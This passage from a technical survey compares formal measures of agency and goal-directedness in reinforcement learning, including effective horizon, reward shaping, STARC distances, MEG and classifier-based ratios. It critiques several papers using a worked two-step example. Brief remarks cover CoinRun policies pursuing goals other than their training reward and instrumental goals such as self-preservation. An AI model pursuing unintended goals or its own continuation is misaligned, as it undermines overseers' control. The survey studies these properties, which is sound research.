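In the two-step example, k = 1 and m = 1 are enough. Trying A at the start gives 1. Trying B and then acting at random gives 2.7 half the time and 0 otherwise, so the procedure picks B half the time, and it always picks A in the second state. Random play after B is enough to find the reward of 3, so the effective horizon is 1, the lowest possible value, even though the greedy shortfall is large.

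The effective horizon is a coarse measure in an environment this small. If the second state gave a reward of 2 instead of 3, choosing B would still be optimal, but following it with random actions would give an average return of only 0.9, less than the certain 1 from A. Averaging many runs would then lead the procedure to choose A. The effective horizon would still be 1, because a single run would lead the procedure to choose B half the time.

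In longer tasks the differences are large. The effective horizon is about as long as the task if only one sequence of actions earns any reward, but it is short and hardly grows with the task's length if every correct action earns a reward. It stays just as short when all those rewards arrive only at the end, because random play still reaches them. The effective horizon thus measures how much search a learner needs, and it can be far shorter than the delay between an action and its reward.

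To test the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues built complete tables of states and transitions for 155 deterministic environments: 67 Atari games, 55 Procgen levels and 33 MiniGrid gridworlds. They limited many of the games to short runs to keep the tables manageable. They then trained two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, on each environment for five million steps.

In 104 of the 155 environments, an agent could act optimally by always choosing the action that would be best if all later actions were random. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of these 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51. Among the environments that PPO solved, learning-time estimates based on the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the actual learning times. For DQN, the correlation was 0.74. A simpler measure, which counts how many steps of reward a planner must consider and ignores everything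 later, had correlations of 0.69 for PPO and 0.58 for DQN. The two algorithms' learning times had a correlation of 0.77 with each other, so there was little room for more accurate estimates.

This is the strongest empirical result for any measure of a reward function discussed here, but it concerns learning difficulty. In a deterministic environment where no choice matters, every policy is optimal and the effective horizon is 1, the same as in the two-step example. The effective horizon is also defined only for deterministic environments, which excludes the twin, and computing it requires the full transition table.

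### Skalse's requirements

Joar Skalse, who works on the theory of reward learning, gave a list of questions to a research group that was trying to define when a reward function is "agentic". *Joar questions*, an unsigned page of working notes from Daily Alignment, includes the list and one participant's answers.

Being agentic could be a yes-or-no property or a matter of degree. All the measures above give degrees, and a yes-or-no answer would require a threshold that nobody has justified. Skalse also raises the need for planning and the harm done by occasional random actions. In simple cases, the greedy shortfall measures the first and the advantage gap measures the second.

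Another question is whether the measure should depend on the transitions. According to the notes, it should not, because otherwise it would describe only how well a reward function suits an environment. But the two-step example and its twin have the same rewards in the same states, and choices matter in only one of them. A score that ignored transitions would be the same for both. Averaging a score over many environments would avoid this, but would require choosing the environments.

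Skalse also wants to know what fraction of all reward functions would count as agentic under a definition. In the two-step example, if all four rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, greedy choice falls short of the optimum for about 40% of reward functions.

The strictest requirement is invariance. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of policies, so Skalse suggests that it shouldn't change whether a reward function is agentic. The same goes for potential shaping. If the definition is relative to one environment, it should also be invariant to redistribution, which changes the rewards for particular next states but not the expected reward for each state and action. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that redistribution can also change the rewards for impossible transitions in any way.

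Policy information capacity fails the redistribution test. Suppose action A leads to one of two endings with equal probability and gives a reward of 1 in both, while action B gives no reward. With two policies, one for each action, the capacity is 1 bit. If A instead gives a reward of 2 in one ending and 0 in the other, every policy keeps its expected return, but the capacity falls to 0.31 bits because the return now gives less information about the policy. Return spread and the advantage gap depend only on expected returns, so they stay the same.

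### Why potential shaping preserves the ranking

Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Engineers use it to give a learner hints, for example by making potential higher nearer a goal. For a run through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted additions are

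$$\left[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\right] + \left[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\right] + \dots + \left[\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})\right]$$

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all of them cancel. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets out, this leaves

$$G' = G + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

In endless runs, the discounted last potential shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In runs that end, *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) requires the potential of the final state to be zero. Every run from the same start then loses the same amount, Φ(s₀). If the start is random, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that every policy's expected return falls by the average potential of the starting states. The ranking of policies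 stays the same in both cases.

The condition on final states is essential. In the two-step example, suppose the final state reached by choosing A at the start had a potential of 3 and every other state had a potential of 0. The return of the policy that chooses A at the start would rise from 1 to 3.7, making it the best policy.

Ng, Harada and Russell published the result for optimal policies in 1999, along with a partial converse. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the converse, which is that this is the only addition to the reward depending only on the transition that preserves optimal policies in every environment, apart from rescaling the reward and adding a constant. It also points out that single steps of a loop can earn shaping reward, though no policy can raise its total by looping. This corrects a common claim that going round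 a loop earns none.

One choice of potential reduces the greedy shortfall to zero. Let Φ be the optimal value of each state, which is 2.7 at the start, 3 in the second state and 0 at every ending. At the start, the reward for A becomes 1 − 2.7 = −1.7, and the reward for B becomes 0.9 × 3 − 2.7 = 0. In the second state, the rewards for A and B become 0 and −3. The greedy policy therefore chooses B and then A, which is optimal.

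| Measure | Two-step example | Twin | Example after shaping | Example with rewards × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return spread, fixed policies | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 | 9.7 |
| Policy information capacity | 1.5 bits | 0 bits | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits |
| Advantage gap, start state | 1.7 | 0 | 1.7 | 17 |
| Advantage gap, second state | 3 | 0 | 3 | 30 |
| Greedy shortfall | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Effective horizon | 1 | undefined | 1 | 1 |

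Dividing by the range of returns would fix the dependence on scale, but the greedy shortfall has no similar fix. In any environment, shaping by the optimal value turns a reward function into an equivalent one for which greedy choice is optimal. A measure that is the same for equivalent reward functions therefore can't define the need for planning by comparison with the immediate reward, so two of Skalse's requirements conflict. The effective horizon avoids this conflict because it compares the returns of complete runs, which shaping shifts by the same amount.

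That invariance makes one of Laidlaw and colleagues' results puzzling. They created 77 shaped versions of the MiniGrid environments and report that the effective horizon predicted the change in learning time, with correlations of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The simpler planning measure did worse for PPO, at 0.20, but better for DQN, at 0.70. Shaping affects how fast algorithms learn, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, but strict potential shaping with zero potential at the end can't change the effective horizon. Perhaps some potential remained when runs reached their time limit, or the calculated values, which were upper bounds, changed even though the horizon itself did not.

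### STARC distances between reward functions

If some reward function served as a standard of agency, others could be scored by their distance from it. Subtracting one set of rewards from another is a poor way to measure that distance. As Skalse explains in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, two reward functions can rank all policies identically and be arbitrarily far apart, or rank them in opposite orders and be arbitrarily close. For example, multiplying all rewards by 1,000 can change them greatly but leaves the ranking the same. If all rewards are close to zero, reversing their signs barely changes them but reverses the ranking.

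*STARC* (2023), a paper by Skalse and colleagues, removes the irrelevant differences before comparing. One version works as follows:

1. Choose a reference policy π, work out its value V^π in each state, and replace each reward with

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\right]$$

2. Divide the results by their overall size, for example the square root of the sum of their squares.
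3. Measure the ordinary distance between the two sets of numbers.

Averaging over next states removes redistribution. Shaping lowers V^π(s) by exactly Φ(s), so it cancels. The division removes scale. With the size and distance given here, the result lies between 0 and 2, where 2 means the rewards are exactly opposite.

With the coin-flipping policy as reference, the rewards in the two-step example become −0.175 for A and 0.175 for B at the start, then 1.5 and −1.5 in the second state. Reducing the reward of 3 to 1 makes A the best choice at the start, and the new reward function is 0.61 away from the original. Changing A's reward at the start from 1 to −10 doesn't change the optimal policy, but the distance from the original is 1.13. STARC takes account of how all policies compare, so two reward functions with the same optimal policy can be further apart than two with different optimal policies.

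### Kapelko's distance from an ideal agent

Kapelko's preprint uses STARC to turn agency into a number. Kapelko writes down an ideal agentic objective, assumes that some reward function would produce the same behaviour, and scores any other objective by its STARC distance from that reward function. A smaller distance means more agency. The ideal agent minimises

$$A = \alpha L_{\text{curiosity}} + \beta L_{\text{empowerment}} + \gamma L_{\text{mesa}}$$

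where α, β and γ are weights (γ is not the discount factor here) and the last term stands for the aims of any optimisers that arise inside the system. The approach has a real attraction, since a STARC distance has the invariances that Skalse asked for. Its problems come mainly from the ideal.

Kapelko stipulates the ideal, gives no values for its weights and allows later work to redefine it. The main support for the ideal is a table that assigns six goals useful to almost any agent, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, to curiosity, empowerment or both. Daily Alignment's *Metric of agency*, a page of notes that overlaps with the preprint, counts any function containing one of the terms as agentic, then points out that the rest of the function could be anything and sets the problem aside. Distance from this ideal measures resemblance to one author's choice, and a different choice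 could reverse the scores.

The formula for curiosity is also wrong as labelled. Kapelko calls it a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a predicted distribution q is from the true distribution p, but writes down the cross-entropy:

$$-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x) = D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) + H(p)$$

KL divergence and cross-entropy are equal when the outcome is certain, a case the preprint mentions, but they differ when outcomes are random. In the start state of the twin, a perfect model has a KL divergence of 0 but a cross-entropy of 1 bit. If curiosity meant minimising cross-entropy, an agent would have a reason to avoid unpredictable situations even after learning everything about them.

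The empowerment term has the wrong sign. The preprint describes a drive to maximise empowerment, but adds it to a quantity that the agent minimises. With a positive weight β, the ideal agent would therefore seek states where it has less control. A negative weight would correct this, but the preprint doesn't specify one.

The step from objective to reward function is weak too. Kapelko argues that a suitable reward function exists because some reward function makes the ideal agent's policy optimal. But a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so this condition doesn't determine which reward function to measure from. Kapelko then claims that two reward functions are close in the STARC sense if the same behaviour is optimal for both. Changing A's reward to −10 in the two-step example gives a counterexample.

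According to the notes, agency must also be independent of the environment, yet empowerment "completely depends on the environment's transition function". STARC depends on that function too. In the twin, where nothing the learner does has any effect, all reward functions that depend only on outcomes become zero everywhere after the first step of the calculation. If the ideal reward also depended only on outcomes, every one of them would be at distance 0 from it and would count as perfectly agentic.

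Kapelko reports no experiment and calculates no agency score for any reward function. To calculate one for the two-step example, a reader would first have to choose the weights, the sign of the empowerment term and the reward function that represents the ideal.

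## Does assuming a goal explain what a learned policy does?

The measures so far score an environment or its rewards. A learned policy needs its own score because it may pursue something other than the rewards it trained on, as the CoinRun policies appear to have done. Three methods score a policy by comparing how well its actions can be explained with and without assuming a goal. For the explanation without a goal, Orseau and colleagues use simple reactive rules, MacDermott and colleagues use chance, and Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, use randomly drawn policies.

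### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues call a system a device if a direct rule from inputs to outputs describes it best, such as "turn right at a wall". They call it an agent if the best description is a goal plus a planner that works out which actions serve the goal. An observer records the system's inputs x and actions y, then calculates how probable the actions are under each kind of description:

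$$M_d(y\mid x)=\sum_d w_d\,d(y\mid x),\qquad M_g(y\mid x)=\sum_u w_u\,\pi_u(y\mid x)$$

The first sum is a weighted average over devices d and the second over goals u. The weights are prior probabilities, which express how plausible the observer finds each device or goal before seeing any actions. With equal prior odds for the two classes, Bayes' rule turns these likelihoods into the probability that the system is an agent:

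$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_g(y\mid x)+M_d(y\mid x)}$$

The agents in the mixture make mistakes. Each takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and the formula averages over all error rates from 0 to 1. If every state has one best action out of |A|, and the system took it in K of T decisions, the likelihood for one goal is

$$\pi_u=\frac{1}{(|A|-1)^{T-K}}\cdot\frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{K}}$$

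In the two-step example, suppose the return is the only candidate goal, and a device has a separate unknown probability of choosing A in each state. One run of the optimal policy (B, then A) has a likelihood of 1/3 under the goal and 1/4 under the devices, so the probability of an agent is 0.57. It rises to 0.85 after 10 runs and 0.98 after 100. The likelihood is higher under the goal because one unknown error rate covers both states, whereas a device needs an unknown for each.

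The choice of priors can determine the result. For the general theory, Orseau and colleagues propose a Solomonoff prior, which gives a device a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length in bits of its shortest program. One such program is an interpreter that takes any goal and plans for it. A device can therefore imitate any agent with a program that is a fixed c bits longer, so the evidence for an agent can never exceed c bits, however long the record.

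The speed prior reduces this problem by also penalising devices for computation time. But the agents in the mixture still aren't penalised for the time they spend planning, so nearly everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest doubling the penalty on the length of a goal's description. They didn't test either prior in their experiments, which used much simpler mixtures.

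### The gridworld paths

The experiments used a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The experimenters moved a triangle along paths they chose, so no learned policy was involved. Each of the four candidate goals was to reach a particular balloon. A device's move depended on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which gave 24 possible situations and about 10¹⁴ possible deterministic devices.

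The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each likelihood. Lower numbers mean a better explanation, and a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
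| Turning whenever a wall is in front | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Changing target partway, agents with one fixed goal | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device |
| Changing target partway, agents that may switch goals | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| 100 random steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

The roundabout path to the blue balloon still counts as agentic because the balloon is hard to reach by reacting to nearby cells. The result for the wall-follower is less informative than it looks because all four candidate goals were balloons, so the mixture contained no agent with the goal of avoiding walls. Orseau and colleagues argue that "when there is a wall in front, turn right" is the simpler description anyway, but the experiment didn't test this.

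For the random path, the method gives the device explanation a probability of 0.92, but neither explanation is good. A model that chooses uniformly among four moves for 100 steps would score 138.6, better than both explanations. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so a poor explanation can get a high probability if the other is worse.

In the two-step example, this feature produces a false positive. Suppose a coin-flipping policy chooses each action exactly half the time in both states over 100 runs. The probability that the policy is an agent is then 0.82, because an agent with a 50% error rate would behave the same way, and the agent explanation has one unknown while the other explanation has two. Adding pure chance as a third explanation would prevent this.

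### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MEG compares the goal with chance from the outset. MacDermott and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference, start from a utility function, which in an MDP can be the return. For each attainable expected return, they take the most random policy that achieves it. This policy adds no assumption about behaviour beyond how well the system does. They prove that in an MDP it is always a soft-optimal policy:

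$$\pi_\beta(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q_\beta(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q_\beta(s,a')}}$$

$$Q_\beta(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[R+\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q_\beta(s',a')}\right]$$

The soft action value Q_β replaces the maximum over later actions in the optimal action value with a smoothed version. The number β sets how strongly the policy favours better actions. At β = 0 the policy chooses actions uniformly at random, and as β grows it approaches the optimal policy. When β is negative, the policy favours worse actions.

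MEG is the best improvement over uniform guessing that any soft-optimal policy achieves in predicting the real policy's actions:

$$\text{MEG}(\pi)=\max_\beta\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\left(\log_2\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\log_2\frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

MacDermott and colleagues report scores in nats. If their mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the utility is 1 for getting it and −1 for missing it, the best-fitting β is 0.69, which gives the same 80% probability of moving towards the cheese. The score is 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits, compared with 1 bit for a mouse that never misses.

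The known-utility algorithm finds β as follows:

1. Choose a starting β and calculate the soft-optimal policy, working backwards from the last decision.
2. Compare its expected return with that of the policy being measured.
3. Raise β if the measured policy earns more, and lower it if the measured policy earns less.
4. Repeat until the two returns match, then calculate the score.

Prediction accuracy has a single peak as β varies, so this search cannot stop at a false maximum. For a perfectly optimal policy, β grows without limit and the score approaches its true value.

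### MEG in the two-step example

This calculation discounts the reward of 3 in the second state to 2.7. The definition requires every run to contain the same number of decisions, so a run that ends early needs a second decision that has no effect.

The optimal policy chooses B and then A. As β grows, the soft-optimal policy predicts both choices with near certainty, while uniform guessing gives each a probability of one half. Each decision contributes 1 bit, so MEG is 2 bits. For the coin-flipping policy, the soft-optimal policy predicts no better than uniform guessing at any value of β, so MEG is 0.

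In the no-control twin, every policy has the same expected return. The only available prediction is therefore the most random policy, which chooses each action with equal probability, so every policy scores 0.

The policy that chooses B twice also scores 2 bits, because a very negative β predicts it perfectly. With the optional minus sign for policies that do worse than random, it scores −2 bits. Everitt and colleagues build the sign into their measure for language models, which is 0 for random performance and negative for anything worse.

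The policy that always takes the larger immediate reward chooses A at the start and scores 0.02 bits. It is consistent, but its return of 1 is close to the coin-flipper's 1.175, so a soft-optimal policy with a similar return is almost random. The score is low because it assumes the policy's goal is the return, which is the wrong goal for this policy. If the utility function counts only the first reward (a discount factor of 0), the same policy is optimal and scores 1 bit.

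### Proved properties and a problem with small samples

MEG stays the same if the utility function is multiplied by any number except zero or shifted by a constant. It also passes Skalse's stricter tests, because redistribution and potential shaping with zero potential at the end leave it unchanged. This is because the most random policy for each level of return depends only on the expected returns of policies.

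MacDermott and colleagues also prove a result about intermediate goals. If every effect of a policy's decisions on some target passes through a set of intermediate variables, the policy is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediates as towards the target. An observer can therefore find evidence of a goal for next week by measuring goal-directedness towards tomorrow's state. But for the same reason, a high score for tomorrow's state does not show whether that state is the policy's final goal or a means to a later one.

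When only recorded runs are available, the average over those runs can replace the expectation in the formula. MacDermott and colleagues describe this estimate as unbiased, which is true for a fixed β but not when β has been fitted to the same runs. Suppose a mouse picks its direction by coin flip and only one run is recorded. Whichever way the mouse goes, some extreme β predicts that move perfectly, so the estimate is always 1 bit although the true value is 0. The error shrinks as the number of runs grows.

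### Unknown goals and the CliffWorld experiments

When the goal is unknown, MEG is the highest score over a class of utility functions. The unknown-utility algorithm represents the class with a neural network that assigns a utility to each state. While fitting β, it adjusts the network to raise the utility of states that the measured policy visits more often than the soft-optimal policy does. This search can get stuck at a poor solution, so it gives only a lower bound on the true maximum.

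MacDermott and colleagues tested both algorithms in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The learner starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without entering the cliff squares along the top row. Wind pushes it one extra square upwards with probability 0.3. The reward is 10 for the goal, −10 for a cliff square and −1 for any other square.

One experiment used optimal policies and enlarged the goal region, which made the task easier. The scores below are in nats.

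| Goal squares | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for an unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

All these policies are optimal, yet the score for the actual reward falls by half or more once the goal has several squares. Extra goal squares make the task easier, so more policies do well and success is weaker evidence of a goal. The score for an unknown utility stays high because each policy heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility that rewards only those squares predicts its actions better than the actual reward does. With one goal square, the unknown-utility score is lower than the actual-reward score. A class of utilities that can represent the actual reward should score at least as high as that reward, so the search probably did not find the best utility.

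The other experiment added random actions to an optimal policy. At an error rate of 0.1, MEG was only 2.4 nats for the actual reward, compared with 26.1 for an unknown utility. At 0.5, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9. If there are four moves to choose from, an error rate of 0.1 should by itself lower the score by about a quarter to a third of the maximum, which is roughly how much the unknown-utility score fell.

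The much larger loss for the actual reward probably arises because MEG assumes a soft-optimal policy, which makes a mistake less often the more it lowers the return. The test policies made mistakes at the same rate everywhere, including next to the cliff, which sharply lowered their return. To match that return, the soft-optimal policy had to become much more random on every square, so it predicted their actions badly.

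Orseau and colleagues' agents make mistakes at a constant rate, so their method would suit these policies better. One could also avoid assuming an error pattern by counting optimal actions, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) does for language models in grid tasks.

### A ratio estimated by a classifier

Xu and Rivera don't score a policy against a particular goal. They measure how much more often it would arise from optimising randomly chosen rewards than from choosing actions at random. They sample policies in three ways:

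- **Random:** choose an action for each state at random.
- **Dense rewards:** draw a reward between −1 and 1 for every transition, then find an optimal or nearly optimal policy.
- **Sparse rewards:** do the same, but give rewards to only some of the transitions and leave the others at or near zero.

Goal-directedness is a ratio of two of these probabilities, for example

$$G(\pi)=\frac{P(\pi\mid\text{dense rewards})}{P(\pi\mid\text{random})}$$

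A ratio of 1 means the policy is no evidence either way. Sparse rewards stand in for simple goals, and Xu and Rivera expect them to require more foresight.

Calculating these probabilities directly would mean solving the environment for an enormous number of reward functions. Xu and Rivera instead generate equal numbers of policies in the two ways and train a classifier to tell them apart. If p is the classifier's probability that a policy came from the reward-based sample, Bayes' rule gives

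$$p=\frac{P(\pi\mid\text{dense rewards})}{P(\pi\mid\text{dense rewards})+P(\pi\mid\text{random})},\qquad G(\pi)=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A classifier that gives p = 0.8 therefore implies a ratio of 4. The formula is exact only if the classifier's probabilities are correct.

In the two-step example, choosing B first is optimal for about 62% of reward functions, because B leads to a further choice. The two deterministic policies that start with B therefore have a ratio of 1.25, and the two that start with A have a ratio of 0.75. Even the best possible classifier would identify a policy's source only 56% of the time. In the twin, if rewards depend only on outcomes, every policy is optimal for every reward function and the ratio is 1.

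The three methods rank the same policies differently:

| Policy in the two-step example | Probability of an agent, 100 runs | MEG | Classifier ratio, if exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, then A (optimal) | 0.98 | 2 bits | 1.25 |
| B, then B (worst) | 0.00 | 2 bits | 1.25 |
| A at the start | 0.50 | 0.02 bits | 0.75 |
| Fair coin in each state | 0.82 | 0 bits | Not defined |

The ratio is the same for the best and worst policies because it does not depend on the actual rewards. The agent mixture rejects the worst policy because that policy takes the best action at the start and the wrong one afterwards, which no constant error rate explains well. MEG counts the same two actions as a well-planned route to the lowest return.

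### What the classifiers detected

Xu and Rivera's main test used 10,000 randomly generated MDPs with 10 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Transitions were deterministic, and every state had a self-loop, an action that leads back to the same state. They solved half of the MDPs for an optimal policy and assigned random policies to the other half.

The classifiers received different descriptions of each policy. The most useful feature was whether the policy took self-loops, followed by the number of states directly reachable from those it visited, and then how long it took to enter a loop. Combining features improved accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.04, and a small neural network did no better than logistic regression. The same features were not enough to separate sparse from dense rewards.

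Policies with fewer self-loops were more likely to be optimal for some reward function. Xu and Rivera see this as support for their measure, because earlier work on POWER predicts that optimal policies tend to keep their options open. But a classifier that relies on self-loops would give a low score to a policy whose goal is to stay where it is, even though that policy is optimal for some reward functions.

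The result also depended on the structure of the MDPs. When Xu and Rivera used random transitions instead and drew 10,000 reward functions, the most common optimal policy appeared only one to three times. They concluded that optimal policies were spread roughly evenly over all policies. But with 10 states and 4 actions there are 1,048,576 deterministic policies, so 10,000 draws would reveal only large differences in how often each policy is optimal.

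A second test used Taxi, a game with 500 states and 6 actions in which a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger. Xu and Rivera used Q-learning, an algorithm that learns action values by trial and error, to train 50 policies on sparse rewards and 50 on dense ones. Their graph neural networks learned to tell the two groups apart. The researchers then checked whether the networks had learned anything about goals.

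In one check, Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions in each policy so that it got stuck in loops and was no longer optimal for any value function under the definition they were testing. The ratings hardly changed. They then replaced every action with a different one while keeping each policy stationary in the same states, and the ratings still didn't change. They took this as strong evidence that the classifiers were tracking how often a policy stays in place. They also question whether the definition behind the check is good, and describe the Taxi results as inconclusive.

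The last test used LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta. Xu and Rivera fine-tuned copies on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or part of a word) in each text, and others from only one or ten tokens chosen at random. A classifier learned to distinguish the copies by their activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text.

The classifier also worked on copies trained on a different set of mathematics problems. It rated one-token training as the most sparse, then ten-token training, then training on every token. It was more than 70% accurate for training on every token. It classified a model trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between whole answers, as sparse about 66% of the time.

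These results show that the amount of feedback during training leaves a detectable trace, at least in this model, but not that the trace is a goal. Every copy in the main comparison learned to predict tokens, and nobody tested whether the sparsely trained copies pursued anything more persistently. Xu and Rivera warn that the classifiers may be responding to the fine-tuning process.

### When the goal is missing

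All three methods can give a low score to a goal-directed policy if the analyst has left out its goal. The clearest example in the experiments is the path that changed target, for which the device explanation was better by 27.7 nats when goals were fixed. Allowing the goal to change made the agent explanation better by 34.2 nats for the same path. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG may be "misleadingly low" if a policy is pursuing a variable that nobody measured. In Xu and Rivera's method, the equivalent error is using a distribution of rewards that rarely produces the policy's actual goal.

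A wrong model of the environment has the same effect. Suppose an analyst's model of the two-step example shows action A in the second state leading to an ending worth 1 instead of 3. Choosing A at the start then looks best, and the MEG of the truly optimal policy falls from 2 bits to 0.16. Orseau and colleagues' method would almost certainly class this policy as a device after 10 runs, because the policy would appear to make a mistake at the start of every run.

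We cannot use behaviour alone to check a policy's goal separately from its environment model. A policy that chooses A at the start may be maximising only immediate rewards, or it may be acting as if the second state were worth little. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* therefore attributes a goal and a believed environment to a system together, and the believed environment doesn't have to match the real one.

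A class of goals that is too broad can explain any policy, which limits the obvious remedy of including more goals. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* proves that every deterministic policy is the unique best policy for some combination of goal and environment. The proof constructs an environment that offers a 3/4 chance of success at each step for as long as the system acts exactly as the policy would. After one deviation, success becomes impossible, so the "goal" amounts to acting as the policy does.

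MEG has the same weakness if the utility function can depend on actions, since every deterministic policy then gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by excluding actions from the target variables. For the same reason, they advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes.

Leaving actions out of the utility function doesn't always help in small environments. In the two-step example, each of the three endings reveals which actions the policy took. If any utility function over endings is allowed, the policy that chooses A scores 1 bit, and the two policies that start with B score 2 bits each. Each score is the highest possible for the meaningful decisions that policy makes, so the scores show only that the policies are deterministic and have control.

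Another option is to penalise complicated goals, as Orseau and colleagues' general theory does. This keeps unusual goals in the class but requires the analyst to decide how much evidence such goals need. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) instead checks whether a system's internal states work as consistent beliefs about a hidden environment and whether its actions are optimal given those beliefs. This check still needs a candidate goal and environment.

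A policy with limited memory can score zero even when it is measured against the right goal. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* describes a driver who wants to leave a motorway at the second exit but cannot remember passing the first. If the driver leaves at each exit with probability p, the chance of success is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2. The best policy without memory is therefore to flip a coin at every exit, but MEG gives that policy 0.

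### Can goal-directedness be measured objectively?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that assuming a goal cannot explain what a learned policy does. In one of their examples, a mouse searches a grid that contains no cheese, so every way of moving is equally good for getting cheese. They accept that MEG is 0 here, but argue that all behaviours are then equally goal-directed towards the cheese. This is not much of a problem for MEG, since a score of 0 means that the behaviour provides no evidence of the goal, but it is a problem for a measure of the share of actions that are optimal, because the mouse would score 100% however it moved.

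In another example, the mouse reaches a black hole whichever way it moves. Its choice has an effect only if the analyst treats the two arrivals as different outcomes. The shared ending in the two-step example raises the same difficulty for empowerment.

Their argument about how precisely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, any food, or cheese now but not later. If all these goals predict the same moves in the grid, they get the same score, and more runs in that grid won't distinguish them. A high MEG is therefore much stronger evidence that some goal explains the behaviour than that a particular goal does.

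Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice competing for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, so a model with one decision-maker in a fixed environment no longer fits. Game theory can model this, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A low score from the simpler model could reflect the model's limits, so they argue that it isn't evidence that the mice lack goals.

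Rajcic and Søgaard extend the criticism to methods that look for goals inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, then trained classifiers to identify the task from a network's weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, though they admit that their choice of classifier may explain the result. The experiment is weak evidence about goals in any case, because the networks sorted points and never acted in an environment. The classifiers were also given raw weights, whereas Xu and Rivera's classifiers used actions and activations.

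## Can agency be read from the record of actions and observations?

Every score of goal-directedness depends on the goals the analyst supplies. Other measures avoid this by using only a record of what a learner observed, what it did and what happened next. They need neither a reward function nor a list of goals, so a researcher can apply them to a running system without knowing what it is for. Their weakness is that the record contains only the actions the learner took.

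### Why a deterministic policy scores zero

The obvious quantity to calculate is how much the action tells an observer about the next state, if the observer already knows the present state. This is the conditional mutual information:

$$I(A;S'\mid S)=H(A\mid S)-H(A\mid S,S')$$

Entropy is never negative, so the score can't exceed H(A|S), the randomness of the policy. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state, so H(A|S) and the score are both 0 in any environment.

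In the start state of the two-step example, the coin-flipping policy scores 1 bit. A policy that chooses B 95% of the time scores at most 0.29 bits, and one that always chooses B scores 0. A learner that has converged to the optimal policy therefore gets the same score as any policy in the no-control twin. Empowerment avoids this by taking a maximum over action distributions.

Lucas and Precup (2026) work through a small example in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, which they call preliminary work. Their environment has two states and two actions. In one state the action determines the next state, and in the other the learner has no control. Under a deterministic policy that takes a different action in each state, 0 bits of information flow from actions to states, even though the learner regularly visits the state where it has full control. The policy that maximises this flow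 has to randomise, choosing between the two actions with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 in the controllable state.

*Active Inference* (2026) describes the same effect in general terms. Once an agent chooses actions by optimising an objective, the range of action distributions available to it shrinks. Empowerment measured over that range shrinks too, so successful training can look like a loss of control.

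Leaving the present state out of the formula doesn't help. Suppose someone carries an umbrella whenever it rains, and rainy days tend to follow rainy days. Carrying the umbrella then gives information about tomorrow's weather without affecting it, so the score is above 0. Correctly including today's weather in the formula brings the score down to 0.

A deterministic policy scores exactly zero only if the recorded state contains everything the policy responds to. Otherwise, the policy can look random, and a hidden common cause of actions and observations can produce a positive score even when the agent controls nothing.

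### Agency gain and the locked action

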